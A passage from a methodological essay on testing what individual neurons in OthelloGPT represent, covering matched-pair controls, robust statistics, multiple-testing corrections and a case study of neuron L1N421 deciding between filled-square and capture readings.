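With the same-length control alone, the neuron that counts filled squares looks like a detector of valid lines, because its output is 3 on the valid line and 2 on the control. The control with the same filled squares removes that difference. Used alone, though, this second control would make a neuron whose activation falls as the run gets longer look like a detector of valid lines, because the run has two discs on the valid line and three on the control. The same-length control would show no difference for this neuron, so a researcher who uses both controls can rule out both the number of filled squares and the length of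 the run as explanations.

A neuron that only detects the player's own disc on F5 passes both tests. The control with the player's own disc on F3 exposes it, because the neuron still responds to F5 even though the move captures nothing in that direction. A neuron that passes this control might still depend only on F3 and F5. Detecting that would require another control in which F4 is empty.

A valid line of length *k* has *k* + 2 conditions: an empty candidate square, *k* opposing discs and an own disc at the end. A strict test needs a control for each condition, which is demanding for long lines. The published descriptions of neurons are also less reliable for these lines. Singh and colleagues derive their descriptions from decision trees, which predict an activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. They warn that such a tree may not capture a rule with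 five conditions, such as the rule for a valid line of length 3.

The formula for occupancy implies that two boards with the same number of moves have the same number of discs. The invalid line has one fewer disc on the run and the square after it, so its board must have one more elsewhere. If the pair also agrees on local occupancy, the extra disc lies outside those seven squares too. The effect on the average should usually be small when the extra disc falls on different squares in different pairs, but the square after the run is empty on every control board. Pairs with the same filled squares on the line don't need an extra disc.

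### Other lines that make the move legal

A neuron might represent the legality of F2 and not the line to its right. Dividing the pairs into two groups separates the two explanations:

| What the neuron responds to | Difference when no other line is valid | Difference when another line is valid on both boards |
|---|---|---|
| The line to the right of F2 | 1 | 1 |
| The legality of F2 | 1 | 0 |

When no other line is valid, the move is legal on one board and illegal on the other, so the activations of both the line neuron and the legality neuron change. When another line is valid on both boards, the move is legal on both, and only the line neuron's activation changes. The two groups need separate results because, if half the pairs came from each, the legality neuron would have an average difference of 0.5 and look like a weaker detector of the line.

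Matching pairs only on whether the board has another valid line does not control for that line's direction. Suppose the other valid line tends to run down from F2 on the valid boards and diagonally on the invalid ones. A neuron that responds to the line down would then have a higher average activation on the valid boards. With few pairs, a researcher can list the other valid lines by direction in the balance table, and with enough data, can require the same direction on both boards in a pair.

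### Lines without a partner

The number of cells grows quickly. A valid line running right from F2 can contain one to five opposing discs. With 60 move numbers, eight levels of local occupancy and the yes-or-no variable for other lines, there are 60 × 5 × 8 × 2 = 4,800 cells for this square and direction. Grouping the moves into bands of five reduces the number to 960. Many cells are empty or have lines of only one kind, which are excluded because they have no match.

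Some valid lines will have no invalid match of the same length. The invalid line must end in an empty square, so the board needs a second empty square besides the candidate. After 59 moves only one square is empty, so no match exists. After 58 moves a match exists only if the last two empty squares lie on the same line with only opposing discs between them. Long runs on late boards are therefore the most likely to lack a match, like the valid line after 52 moves in the worked example. Losing that line did no harm because the effect of validity in the example is always 0.30. If the neuron responded only to valid lines on late boards, the five remaining pairs could miss the response completely.

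For this reason, a count of dropped lines should be broken down by move number and line length. If a paper reports only that 17% of the valid lines were dropped, readers can't tell that all of them were late in the game. The mean difference describes only the valid lines that were matched, and the paper should say so when it states the result.

Cao and colleagues lost examples in a similar way in an experiment on moves that flip exactly one disc. Each move needed a control move whose new disc and captured discs were all off the lines through the flipped disc's square, and only 3,194 of 4,000 moves had one. They had collected 4,000 moves to fill a quota of 40 examples at each move number from 10 to 34. In another dataset from the same study, 1,665 of the eligible games had their test move at move 20, so they selected 20 games at each move number for the final comparison.

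Using the same number of pairs for each move number stops the most common move number from dominating the result. But move 10 then counts as much as move 34, so a researcher who wants the average over all valid lines has to reweight the pairs.

Generating new games usually provides more partners and is safer than taking more games from an existing file. Cao and colleagues read their alphabetically sorted file through a shuffling tool that holds 10,000 games at a time, so a request for 1,000 games drew on only the first 11,000 of 990,623 rows. Changing the random seed replaced about 80% of the games, but the new ones came from the same 11,000 rows. Neighbouring games in a sorted file have similar openings, so pairs from such a sample could match on every listed variable and still represent only a few openings. Choosing row numbers from the whole file avoids this problem.

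A smaller board also reduces the number of cells. alfredclwong worked with a model of 6×6 Othello that predicts legal moves with 99.97% accuracy. On that board, a valid line is possible for 316 combinations of playable square, direction and length, compared with 960 on the full board, and a game has at most 32 moves. The small model could be used to test the matching procedure with less work, though the results would not show what any particular neuron in OthelloGPT does.

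### How wide the bands should be

In the worked example, bands of five moves left an error of 0.016. Bands of 20 moves would keep more lines, but a valid line after 38 moves could then be paired with an invalid line after 21, and that gap alone would add 0.17 to the difference.

Fixed bands can also exclude close pairs while allowing more distant ones. If a band covers moves 10 to 14, boards after 10 and 14 moves can be paired, but boards after 14 and 15 cannot. A caliper avoids this by allowing any pair whose move numbers differ by no more than a set amount, such as two. The order of pairing then matters, because one valid line may be matched with the only partner available to another. Starting with the lines that have the fewest possible partners keeps more pairs.

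Researchers should match line length exactly rather than in bands. A run of one disc and a run of two end on different squares, and a neuron such as L5N415 appears to check specific squares. If both lengths were in one band, a researcher could compare a valid line through F3 to F4 with an invalid line through F3 and F4 to F5, and so mix the two kinds of control without noticing.

Restricting one variable to a narrow range does not control the others. Cao and colleagues had this problem when comparing eight types of sparse autoencoder. With each type's default settings, the average number of active units per input ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so a difference in performance could have come from that number rather than from the design. They chose one version of each type close to a common target of about 219, which narrowed the range to 184–260. F1 scores for reconstructing the board still ranged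 from 0.464 to 0.938.

### Matching on part of the feature

Matching on a variable that is part of the feature, or follows from it, removes the difference under study or creates a new one. Statisticians call this over-matching. In the clearest case, a researcher matches lines on both their length and the state of the square after the run. No valid line can then be paired with an invalid one, because these two facts determine whether a line is valid.

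Other cases are harder to notice because the program still finds pairs. Suppose that local occupancy includes the squares on the line, and the researcher also matches on length. The valid line has a disc after its run and the invalid line does not, so the two counts can be equal only if the invalid board has another disc to make up for it:

```
               F2  F3  F4  F5  F6
Valid line     ?   T   M   .   .
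Invalid line   ?   T   .   M   .
```

Both lines have length 1 and two filled squares. The requirement leaves the difference at F4 and adds another at F5. A neuron that responds to an empty F5 would now activate more on the valid line, although F5 does not affect whether this line is valid. Leaving the line out of the occupancy count, as in the worked example, avoids this.

Matching on the number of legal moves causes a similar problem. When no other line makes F2 legal, a valid line there adds one legal move, so requiring equal totals selects invalid boards with an extra legal move elsewhere. Matching on the probability that the model gives to F2 would be worse. If the neuron helps the model predict F2 when the line is valid, that probability partly results from the neuron's activation, and pairs with equal probabilities would tend to be those in which the neuron made little difference.

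A useful test is whether the variable could change while the line stayed the same. The number of discs around F2 and the number of moves played could both do so. Changing the disc at the end of the line would change the line itself, so the researcher has to handle that disc with separate controls.

### Variables that nobody listed

A researcher could easily overlook some variables, such as whether the opponent's last move turned over discs on the line. If this happened more often in one group than in the other, a neuron that responds to newly turned discs would produce a false difference between the groups. A program can calculate this variable from the game, so the simplest remedy is to add it to the balance table and, if the groups differ, to match on it.

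For variables that nobody has thought of, Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis gives a way to calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that an unlisted variable makes one board in a pair up to Γ (gamma) times as likely as the other to be the one with the valid line. If Γ is 1, the two boards are equally likely. In the worst case, the variable also determines which board has the higher activation. If the neuron does not respond to validity, the probability that the valid line has the higher activation in any one pair is then at most:

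Γ / (1 + Γ)

In this example, the valid line has the higher activation in 70 of 100 independent pairs. The table gives the largest probability of a count of 70 or more if validity has no effect.

| Γ | Highest chance per pair | Highest chance of 70 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The probability reaches 0.05 when Γ is about 1.6. An unlisted variable of that strength could therefore explain the result, but only if it also predicted the activations almost perfectly. The calculation cannot show whether such a variable exists.

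A researcher can judge whether a threshold of 1.6 is reassuring by comparing it with the ratio for a known variable. In case A from the previous section, 80% of the valid lines and 30% of the invalid ones came from late boards. In a random pair with one late board and one early board, the late board is therefore about 9.3 times as likely as the early one to have the valid line, since (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 9.3. A forgotten variable as uneven as game phase in that case could easily explain 70 out of 100. A researcher can make the same calculation for any variable that a program can compute, such as whether the last move turned over a disc on the line.

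## Checking for outliers with medians and paired differences

Suppose that ten matched pairs give these paired differences (valid minus invalid) for an invented neuron:

0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.03, −0.02, 0.01, −0.03, 0.02, −0.01, 4.99

The ten differences add up to 5.00, and the last pair contributes 4.99 of that. The mean of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that the neuron activates more on valid lines.

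| Summary | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | The average difference, but not how many pairs contribute to it |
| Mean without the last pair | 0.001 | The other nine pairs show almost no effect |
| Median | 0.005 | The difference in a typical pair is close to zero |
| Positive differences | 5 of the 9 that are not zero | Validity barely predicts which board has the higher activation |

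These data support a much narrower claim, that the activation was far higher on one valid board than on its partner.

The median is 0.005, halfway between the fifth and sixth differences in order of size, 0.00 and 0.01. If the last difference were 0.04, the mean would also be 0.005. If it were 499, the mean would be 49.9 and the median would not change.

Since GELU never outputs less than about −0.17, a difference of 4.99 requires an activation of at least 4.82 on the valid board. An extreme activation on the invalid board would give a large negative difference, which can hide an effect in the mean. For example, nine differences of 0.3 and one of −5 have a mean of −0.23 but a median of 0.3.

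Published work on OthelloGPT often relies on means. In *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, Maar compares mean activation differences with the magnitude of GELU's minimum, about 0.17, to judge whether a neuron is positive when a rule is true and negative otherwise. The mean of 0.50 in the example is well above that threshold, but it reflects only one pair in ten.

### The median of the differences and the difference of the medians

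There are two ways to compare medians, and they can disagree even about the direction of an effect:

| | Valid line | Invalid line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Pair 3 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Median of the column | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Mean of the column | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The median of the differences is +1, but the difference of the medians is 2 − 4 = −2. The median valid line belongs to pair 2 and the median invalid line belongs to pair 3, so subtracting them compares two unmatched boards. Means do not have this problem, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means. Both calculations add and subtract the same six numbers.

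The median of the differences is the right summary for matched pairs because each difference compares a valid line with its matched invalid line. If a paper reports only "the difference in median activation", readers can't tell whether it used this median or subtracted one group's median from the other's.

### Tests and intervals for paired differences

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. If validity has no effect and the matching has left no confound, a non-zero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, like the result of a coin toss. In the example, five of nine are positive. The probability of five or more heads in nine tosses is:

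(126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 256 / 512 = 0.5

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get five, six, seven, eight and nine heads. A two-sided test, which also counts results equally far in the other direction, gives a p-value of 1. Eight positive differences out of nine would give 0.039, and seven would give 0.18. The sign test assumes that the pairs are independent but makes no assumption about the sizes of the differences. Because it ignores those sizes, it can miss an effect that appears as a few large positive differences among many small negative ones.

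The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of the information about the size of the differences. It drops the zero, ranks the other differences by absolute value, and gives tied values their average rank.

| Size of difference | Signs | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +, −, − | 2 |
| 0.02 | +, +, − | 5 |
| 0.03 | +, − | 7.5 |
| 4.99 | + | 9 |

The positive ranks add up to 28.5 and the negative ones to 16.5. Randomly chosen signs would give a split at least this uneven 54% of the time, so there is again no evidence of an effect. The largest difference has rank 9 whether it is 0.04 or 499. The test assumes that the pairs are independent and that the differences would be symmetric around zero if validity had no effect. Treating the result as evidence about the median also requires the differences to be symmetric when there is an effect, which they are not for a neuron that is usually off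 and sometimes strongly on.

A sign-flip test keeps the actual size of each difference but randomizes its sign. It repeats this many times and counts how often the mean is at least as large as the observed one. *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025), a brain-imaging study, uses 10,000 sign flips to compare two models' predictions at each voxel, a small volume of the brain. In the ten-pair example, the mean reaches 0.50 only if the last difference stays positive and the others add up to at least 0.01. Each condition holds half the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.25. The assumptions are the same as for the basic signed-rank test.

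Even an ordinary paired t-test would not find a significant effect here. The standard error is 0.50, as large as the mean, because the outlier increases both. Replacing 4.99 with 499 would leave the ratio of the mean to the standard error at about 1. The outlier is therefore most misleading when a paper gives a mean without a measure of uncertainty.

A trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the differences from each end before averaging. Removing 10% from each end drops −0.03 and 4.99 and leaves a mean of 0.005. Removing 20% gives the same mean. The researcher has to choose the share before seeing the results, and has to assume that the middle of the distribution is what matters.

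The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of any of these summaries. A program draws ten pairs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats and keeping the two activations in each pair together, then calculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

In the example, about 35% of the samples omit the last pair and have a mean near zero. About 39% include it once and have a mean near 0.5, and most of the rest include it two or three times. The 95% interval for the mean runs from about −0.01 to 1.5, while the interval for the median is only about −0.015 to 0.025. A histogram of the resampled means would have separate clusters near 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which shows that the result depends on one pair.

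The bootstrap assumes that the pairs are independent and that the sample represents the population. It cannot account for kinds of boards missing from the sample, and with only ten pairs its intervals are often too narrow.

### Pairs that share a game

Positions from the same game are not independent. Two boards three moves apart have most of their discs in common, so an unusual board is likely to have unusual neighbours. When training their probes, Cao and colleagues allowed for this by keeping all 58 positions from each game together, in either the training data or the test data.

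Treating pairs from the same game as independent can make weak evidence look strong. In the example used for Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis, 70 of 100 independent pairs had a positive difference, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00004. But if the pairs came from ten games, with ten pairs each, and all the differences within a game had the same sign, there would be only ten independent observations. Seven of them would be positive, which gives a p-value of 0.17.

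Real data usually lie between these extremes. If each game supplies *m* pairs and two differences from the same game have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent pairs by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten pairs per game and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 100 pairs then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

The remedy is to resample whole games, drawing games at random and including every pair from each one drawn. The same principle applies to other groups of related results. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), for example, resamples starting positions and keeps all the results for each position together. The method assumes that the games are independent and needs a reasonable number of them. An interval based on ten games is unreliable even if they supply thousands of pairs.

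The two boards in a matched pair often come from different games, which complicates resampling. If game A supplies one board for a pair with game B and another for a pair with game C, all three games are linked. A program can resample linked groups as units, but in a large sample the links may join nearly all the games into one group. It is simpler to generate enough games to use each one in only one pair.

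Data on human chess show how common this dependence can be. In the preprint *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, which has not been peer reviewed, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that a chess engine rates as equal. These positions occur 16.1 million times in the data, but 70% of those occurrences come from games that reached at least two of the positions. All the occurrences in a game share its result, so treating them as separate results would overstate the evidence.

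### Real effects with a median of zero

A neuron can respond to validity even if its median paired difference is near zero. Suppose the difference is 2.0 in three of ten pairs and zero in the other seven, so the mean is 0.6 and the median is zero. A few outliers could produce this pattern, but so could a neuron that detects valid lines in only one direction, if those three pairs are the ones that run in that direction.

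This pattern is plausible in OthelloGPT. Singh and colleagues describe their decision trees for neurons as "ORs of ANDs". Each AND is a combination of board conditions, and the neuron activates if any combination is present. A neuron whose combinations cover only a few of the patterns that make moves legal would have a median difference of zero across all valid lines.

Trimming can remove such an effect. The 10% trimmed mean of the ten differences is 0.5, the 20% trimmed mean is 0.33, and the 30% trimmed mean is zero. The sign test can still detect the effect because it drops the zeros, but three positive differences out of three give a one-sided p-value of only 0.125. With 100 pairs, of which 30 have a difference of 2.0 and the rest are zero, the median is still zero but the sign test's p-value is about one in a billion.

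Real activations are rarely exactly equal, so in practice the 70 zeros would be tiny positive or negative differences. If half of them were positive, 65 of the 100 differences would be positive, giving a p-value of 0.002, which is much weaker evidence than with exact zeros. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a threshold in advance, such as 0.1, and treating differences smaller than that in either direction as zero. In the example with the 4.99 outlier, this threshold would leave only one pair, which is too few for any test.

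It also helps to report the share of pairs that exceed the threshold and the average difference among them. "A difference of 2.0 in 30% of pairs" describes the neuron better than a mean of 0.6 or a median of zero.

Another option is to compare the full distributions of activations, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does for neurons that respond to particular languages. The paper calculates an overlap coefficient, the area that two distributions share, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Earlier methods counted how often a neuron's activation was positive in each language. If the invented neuron outputs 0 on every invalid line and 2.0 on 30% of valid lines, the overlap is 0.7.

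The change mattered most for English. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the method found English neurons that the earlier methods had missed, including some whose activations were distinctive only in the negative range. Setting the English neurons to their average activation in the other languages made the model noticeably worse at predicting English text. Removing the neurons that the earlier methods had assigned to English had no measurable effect. Because the overlap coefficient compares groups rather than pairs, it would supplement the paired differences in an Othello study, not replace them.

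### Telling a sub-case from an accident

The researcher should look first at the extreme pairs. For the pair with a difference of 4.99, the program can replay both games and check that the labels "mine" and "theirs" are correct, that the line is valid, and that neither board follows the first move of a game, where the residual stream is abnormally large. If the pair passes these checks, the researcher can look for other boards with the same discs on the line and see whether the activation is also high on those.

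If there are more extreme pairs, the researcher can split the data by direction, line length or game phase. In the next table, two invented neurons have the same overall results for valid lines from F2. Each has a difference of 2.0 in 30 of 100 pairs and zero in the other 70.

| Direction from F2 | Pairs | Neuron P: pairs with a difference of 2.0 | Neuron Q: pairs with a difference of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
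| Right | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Up | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Up and right | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| Down | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Down and right | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron P responds to valid lines that run to the right, with a median of 2.0 for that direction and zero for the others. Neuron Q responds in about 30% of pairs whatever the direction, so direction does not explain its activations. Chance is also unlikely to explain them, since 30 differences are positive and none is negative. The researcher would next split the pairs by other properties, such as line length or whether the opponent's last move turned over a disc on the line.

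Trying many splits makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance. If there are only three extreme pairs and each is equally likely to fall in any of five directions, the chance that all three fall in the same one is 4%. If the researcher tries ten independent splits of this kind, the chance that at least one puts all three pairs together rises to 34%. A pattern found this way is a hypothesis that the researcher needs to test on new games.

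The test on new games should use only the sub-case and threshold that the first sample suggested. For neuron P, this means predicting a difference near 2.0 in nearly all new pairs to the right of F2. For the single outlier, the test should measure how often such a difference recurs. If one pair in ten were like the outlier, the chance of finding none in 100 new independent pairs would be about 0.00003.

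The new games must not repeat earlier ones, and using a different random seed does not guarantee this. Cao and colleagues needed separate games for two of their analyses, so they removed any game whose complete list of moves appeared in both.

Park's chess study is an example of a thorough repeat. For each position, Park measured how far White's results differed from what the players' ratings predicted, using two sets of games with no player accounts in common. Park then tested how well the first measurement predicted the second, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the full difference carries over. The value was 0.69 overall and 0.94 for the most popular positions, whose results were less noisy. The pattern also appeared in games played eight months later. An Othello researcher could do the same for a neuron by calculating its mean difference for each square and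 direction in two separate sets of games.

### Why a median cannot repair bad matching

Medians and trimmed means protect against a few extreme pairs, but not against a confound that affects most of the pairs. Suppose a researcher studies the neuron from case A, which responds only to game phase, using a dataset where 80% of the valid lines and 30% of the invalid ones are on late boards. The researcher pairs these lines at random, without matching on game phase.

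| Valid line | Invalid line | Share of pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Early | 56% | +0.8 |
| Same phase | Same phase | 38% | 0 |
| Early | Late | 6% | −0.8 |

The mean difference is still 0.40, the 20% trimmed mean is 0.48, and the median is 0.8, so the median exaggerates the false effect. About 90% of the non-zero differences are positive, and with enough pairs the sign test would give an extremely small p-value. No pair is an outlier, and a bootstrap would give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

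Only matching on game phase removes the false effect, so the balance table should come before any of the tests. A result that holds for the mean, the median and the sign test is robust to outliers, but the same confound can bias all three.

### Testing thousands of neurons

A researcher who tests every neuron in a network will find some that pass by chance. In a well-known example from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where the signal seemed to follow the photographs. These findings disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of places tested. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure showed the results before the correction. *Go Figure* recommends showing the results both before and after correction.

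*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a language model. It ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of BERT with random weights, then tested whether directions in each layer's activations correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, although the network had never been trained.

If none of OthelloGPT's 16,384 neurons responded to validity, a test at the 0.05 level would still pick out about 819. With ten independent pairs and no ties, all ten differences would have the same sign with probability 2/1,024, so about 32 neurons would show this by chance. The neurons are all tested on the same boards, so their errors are related, and an unusual sample could produce many more or many fewer false findings than expected.

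The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 neurons, the level becomes 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. In a two-sided sign test, a neuron would need at least 20 pairs with the same sign to be significant at that level, so no neuron could pass with ten pairs. If the researcher tests each neuron on all 304 combinations of square and direction, there are nearly five million tests, and the minimum rises to 28 pairs. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons that represent single concepts in models of tabular data, uses a Bonferroni correction when it combines two p-values for each neuron and concept.

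Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which can be too strict for a first search. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the neurons that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

p-value at rank *k* ≤ *k* × 0.05 / 16,384

Every neuron up to that rank passes. If the last p-value to meet the condition is at rank 1,000, where the limit is about 0.003, then 1,000 neurons pass. On average, no more than about 50 of them should be false findings. The usual guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way.

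Ranking neurons by their mean difference makes outliers a bigger problem. One huge activation can move a neuron to the top of a list of 16,384, so many of the highest-ranked neurons will be like the one in the ten-pair example. Even for neurons that do respond to validity, the differences at the top of the list will tend to be too high, because positive random errors raise a neuron's rank. The researcher should therefore estimate the size of the effect again on new games.

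Researchers can also use the new games to check whether the search finds the same neurons again. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends this comparison across datasets. A classifier trained on one dataset may work on another because the information is spread over many neurons, even if the neurons it selected have no special role. If a researcher ranked the 2,048 neurons in one layer separately on two sets of games and took the top 20 from each ranking, the two lists would share an average of 0.2 neurons by chance. An overlap of 15 would be strong evidence that the ranking is repeatable, although a confound present in both sets could also produce it.

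Corrections for multiple testing deal only with chance. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with an imitation by GPT-4 and reports 27,122 significant neurons out of 32,768 in GPT-2 Medium. Chance would account for only about 1,600 at the 0.05 level. But the count is poor evidence that these neurons represent literary style, because the comparison uses overlapping segments from one story and one imitation, so the segments are not independent, and the texts differ in much more than literary quality. The paper also gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another.

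A network with random weights is a stricter baseline than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. An Othello researcher could run the whole matched analysis on 20 copies of the model with random weights and count how many neurons pass in each. If more neurons passed in the trained model than in any random copy, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048. This comparison tests only the number of neurons found, because neuron 415 in one copy has no counterpart in another. Each neuron still needs its own test on new games.

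## Neuron L1N421: filled squares or captured discs?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report by Lin and colleagues dated 2 July 2024, describes the neuron L1N421 in OthelloGPT's second layer. According to their rule, the neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It then shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". These squares lie directly below A4, and D4 is one of the four centre squares, so it is never empty.

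The rule for L1N421 is based on whether the squares are filled, not on whether the move captures the discs in them. The evidence for this reading is a few games in which B4 and C4 were filled and the move to A4 captured neither disc. Without those games, a neuron with this output could easily be a capture detector, because a move to A4 can capture discs down the column, and the model should then label those discs "theirs" since the opponent moves next.

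### From a probe to a neuron

The working notes behind the report, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, begin with a position from the first of 50 test games, after a move to A4 on the sixth turn. After layer 0, a linear probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly classified C4 as "theirs".

To measure how much each part of the layer had contributed, Lin and colleagues took the dot product of its output with the probe's direction for "C4 is mine", where a negative result means a push towards "theirs". The layer-1 MLP contributed −0.77 and the attention heads 0.19, while the stream entering the layer contributed −0.07. (Only the relative sizes matter.) The MLP's share is itself a sum over 2,048 neurons, and each neuron contributes:

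activation × (output weights · direction for "C4 is mine")

L1N421 was one of a handful of neurons with especially large negative contributions, and accounted for about 37% of the change. Its output weights point away from "mine" for B4 and D4 as well as C4, so any positive activation pushes all three squares towards "theirs". Two others, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30% of the MLP's contribution and also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

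Lin and colleagues split L1N421's input in the same way to find out what had activated it. The weighted sum w · x adds up the outputs of each earlier part of the model to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's input weights. Nearly all of the layer-0 MLP's contribution came from one neuron, L0N260, which activates when a player has just moved to A4.

L0N260 is one of a family of "move detector" neurons. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion set of notes, reports one in layer 0 for each of the 60 playable squares. For example, L0N1442 activates only on the move to B3. These neurons are simple to explain because their input comes almost entirely from the vector for the latest move.

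About 60% of L1N421's input in the first game came from the move to A4, either directly or through L0N260. Since the neuron accounted for 37% of the change at C4, the path from A4 through L1N421 accounts for about 0.60 × 0.37 = 22% of that change, within the 20–25% range given in the notes. The layer-0 attention heads supplied the rest of the neuron's input in roughly equal amounts, which Lin and colleagues did not try to interpret.

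### How L0N377 suppresses the neuron

In game 11 (games and moves are numbered from zero), a player moved to A4 while B4 was still empty, and L1N421 did not activate. The table compares the neuron's inputs in this game with those in the first game.

| Source of input to L1N421 | Game 0, move index 5, B4 filled | Game 11, move index 28, B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the latest move and its position | 1.00 | 1.16 |
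| Layer-0 attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Layer-0 MLP | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Layer-1 attention | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total, before adding the constant b | 3.54 | 0.48 |

L0N260 was active in both games. In game 11, a second layer-0 neuron, L0N377, was also active and lowered L1N421's input by more than L0N260 raised it. Of the 50 games, L0N377 activated only in the five where the move to A4 came before the move to B4.

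Lin and colleagues then traced how L0N377 depends on B4. The move to A4 raises its input in every game. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, attention heads 1, 4 and 5 of layer 0 carry a large negative signal from its position to the current one, and L0N377 stays off. If B4 has not appeared, nothing cancels the increase from A4, so L0N377 activates and suppresses L1N421.

This path supports the filled-squares reading for B4. Discs never leave the board, so if B4 appears earlier in the move list, the square is filled. Its appearance there does not determine the disc's current colour, because later moves may have flipped it.

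The path accounts for only part of the difference between the two games. The layer-0 MLP's contribution fell by 1.70, but the attention heads' direct contribution also fell by 1.30, and the notes do not explain the second drop. The two positions are 23 moves apart and differ in much more than B4, so that drop could reflect game phase, other filled squares or the colours of the discs. A pair matched on move index would narrow down the causes.

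### The 13 games

A move to A4 may capture along the top row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for games in which at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after the move. They found 13 such games among the 50.

The diagram shows five possible columns just before Black moves to A4, with X for a black disc and O for a white one. Black captures down the column only in the first. In the others, the move is legal only if it captures along a different line.

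```
                              A4  B4  C4  D4  E4  F4
Black captures B4 and C4      ?   O   O   X   X   .
Black disc on B4              ?   X   O   X   X   .
White run, nothing behind it  ?   O   O   O   O   .
C4 empty                      ?   O   .   X   X   .
B4 empty                      ?   .   X   X   X   .
```

White moves next, so black discs become "theirs" and white discs "mine". The table sorts the 50 games by the state of the two squares after the move.

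| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | Capture down the column | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | possible | on |
| B4 "theirs", C4 "mine" | 5 | no | on |
| Both "mine" | 2 | no | on |
| At least one empty | 6 | no | off |

Of three descriptions of L1N421, only "A4 has just been filled, and B4 and C4 are filled" fits all 50 games. If the neuron responded to any move to A4, it would have been on in every game, but it was off in six. It was also on in seven of the 13 games in the last three rows, where it would have been off if it responded to captures down the column.

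Those seven games are the only ones known to distinguish a neuron that detects filled squares from one that detects captures. To capture down the column from A4, Black needs a white disc on B4 and, on C4, either another white disc or the black disc that ends the run. Both squares are filled in every such capture, so both neurons would be on. In the six games with an empty square, both would be off.

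An unpaired average would have hidden this. If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, the mean is 1 for the 37 games where both squares became "theirs" and 7/13, or 0.54, for the other 13. The gap of 0.46 makes L1N421 look like a detector of discs that have just become "theirs". The whole gap comes from the six games with an empty square and disappears without them.

In the seven games, the neuron pushed at least one square towards the wrong colour. Lin and colleagues report that the model took longer to represent these squares correctly. They counted a square as "mine" or "theirs" when the probe gave that label a probability above 0.8. C4 first met this threshold for "mine" after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two.

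The delay is weaker evidence than the activations. In games 26 and 39, the probe already classified one of the squares as "theirs" after layer 0, before L1N421 had any effect. The notes also include no comparable timings for games in which the push was correct.

### How much the 50 games establish

Lin and colleagues derived the rule from the exceptions in these 50 games, so its perfect fit to the same games is not an independent test. They first conjectured that a move to A4 was enough, then added the conditions on B4 and C4 when they saw where the neuron stayed off. New games could contain exceptions to the revised rule too.

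The sample is also small. If the neuron were off in 35% of positions with filled squares and no capture, there would still be about a 5% chance of it being on in all seven games. The data therefore show that the neuron doesn't need a capture to turn on, but it could still often be off without one.

The condition on C4 has much less support than the condition on B4. Of the six games with an empty square, five had B4 empty and only game 36 had C4 empty. L0N377 was not active in game 36, so some other part of the model must have kept L1N421 off. The notes do not include a trace of that mechanism.

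Lin and colleagues grouped games by final colour rather than by capture, so the 37 games where both squares became "theirs" may include positions in which Black already held B4 and C4 and captured nothing down the column. The neuron was on in all 37, so any such position would be further evidence against the capture reading. A program could find such positions by replaying the games.

The notes record only whether the neuron was on, judged from its page on OthelloScope, a website that displays the activations of OthelloGPT's neurons. A neuron with an activation of 3.0 after captures and 2.0 when the squares are filled without a capture would be recorded as on in both cases. Filled squares would be enough to turn it on, but the size of its activation would also carry information about captures.

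Lin and colleagues did not match the games by phase. In the seven games with filled squares and no capture, the move to A4 came at an average index of 38.9, compared with 34.7 in the six games with an empty square. The standardized difference is 0.25, which is at the guideline Stuart cites. A simple effect of game phase is still unlikely, because the neuron was on at indices 5, 11 and 57 and off at index 50.

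The published list also allows four close matches:

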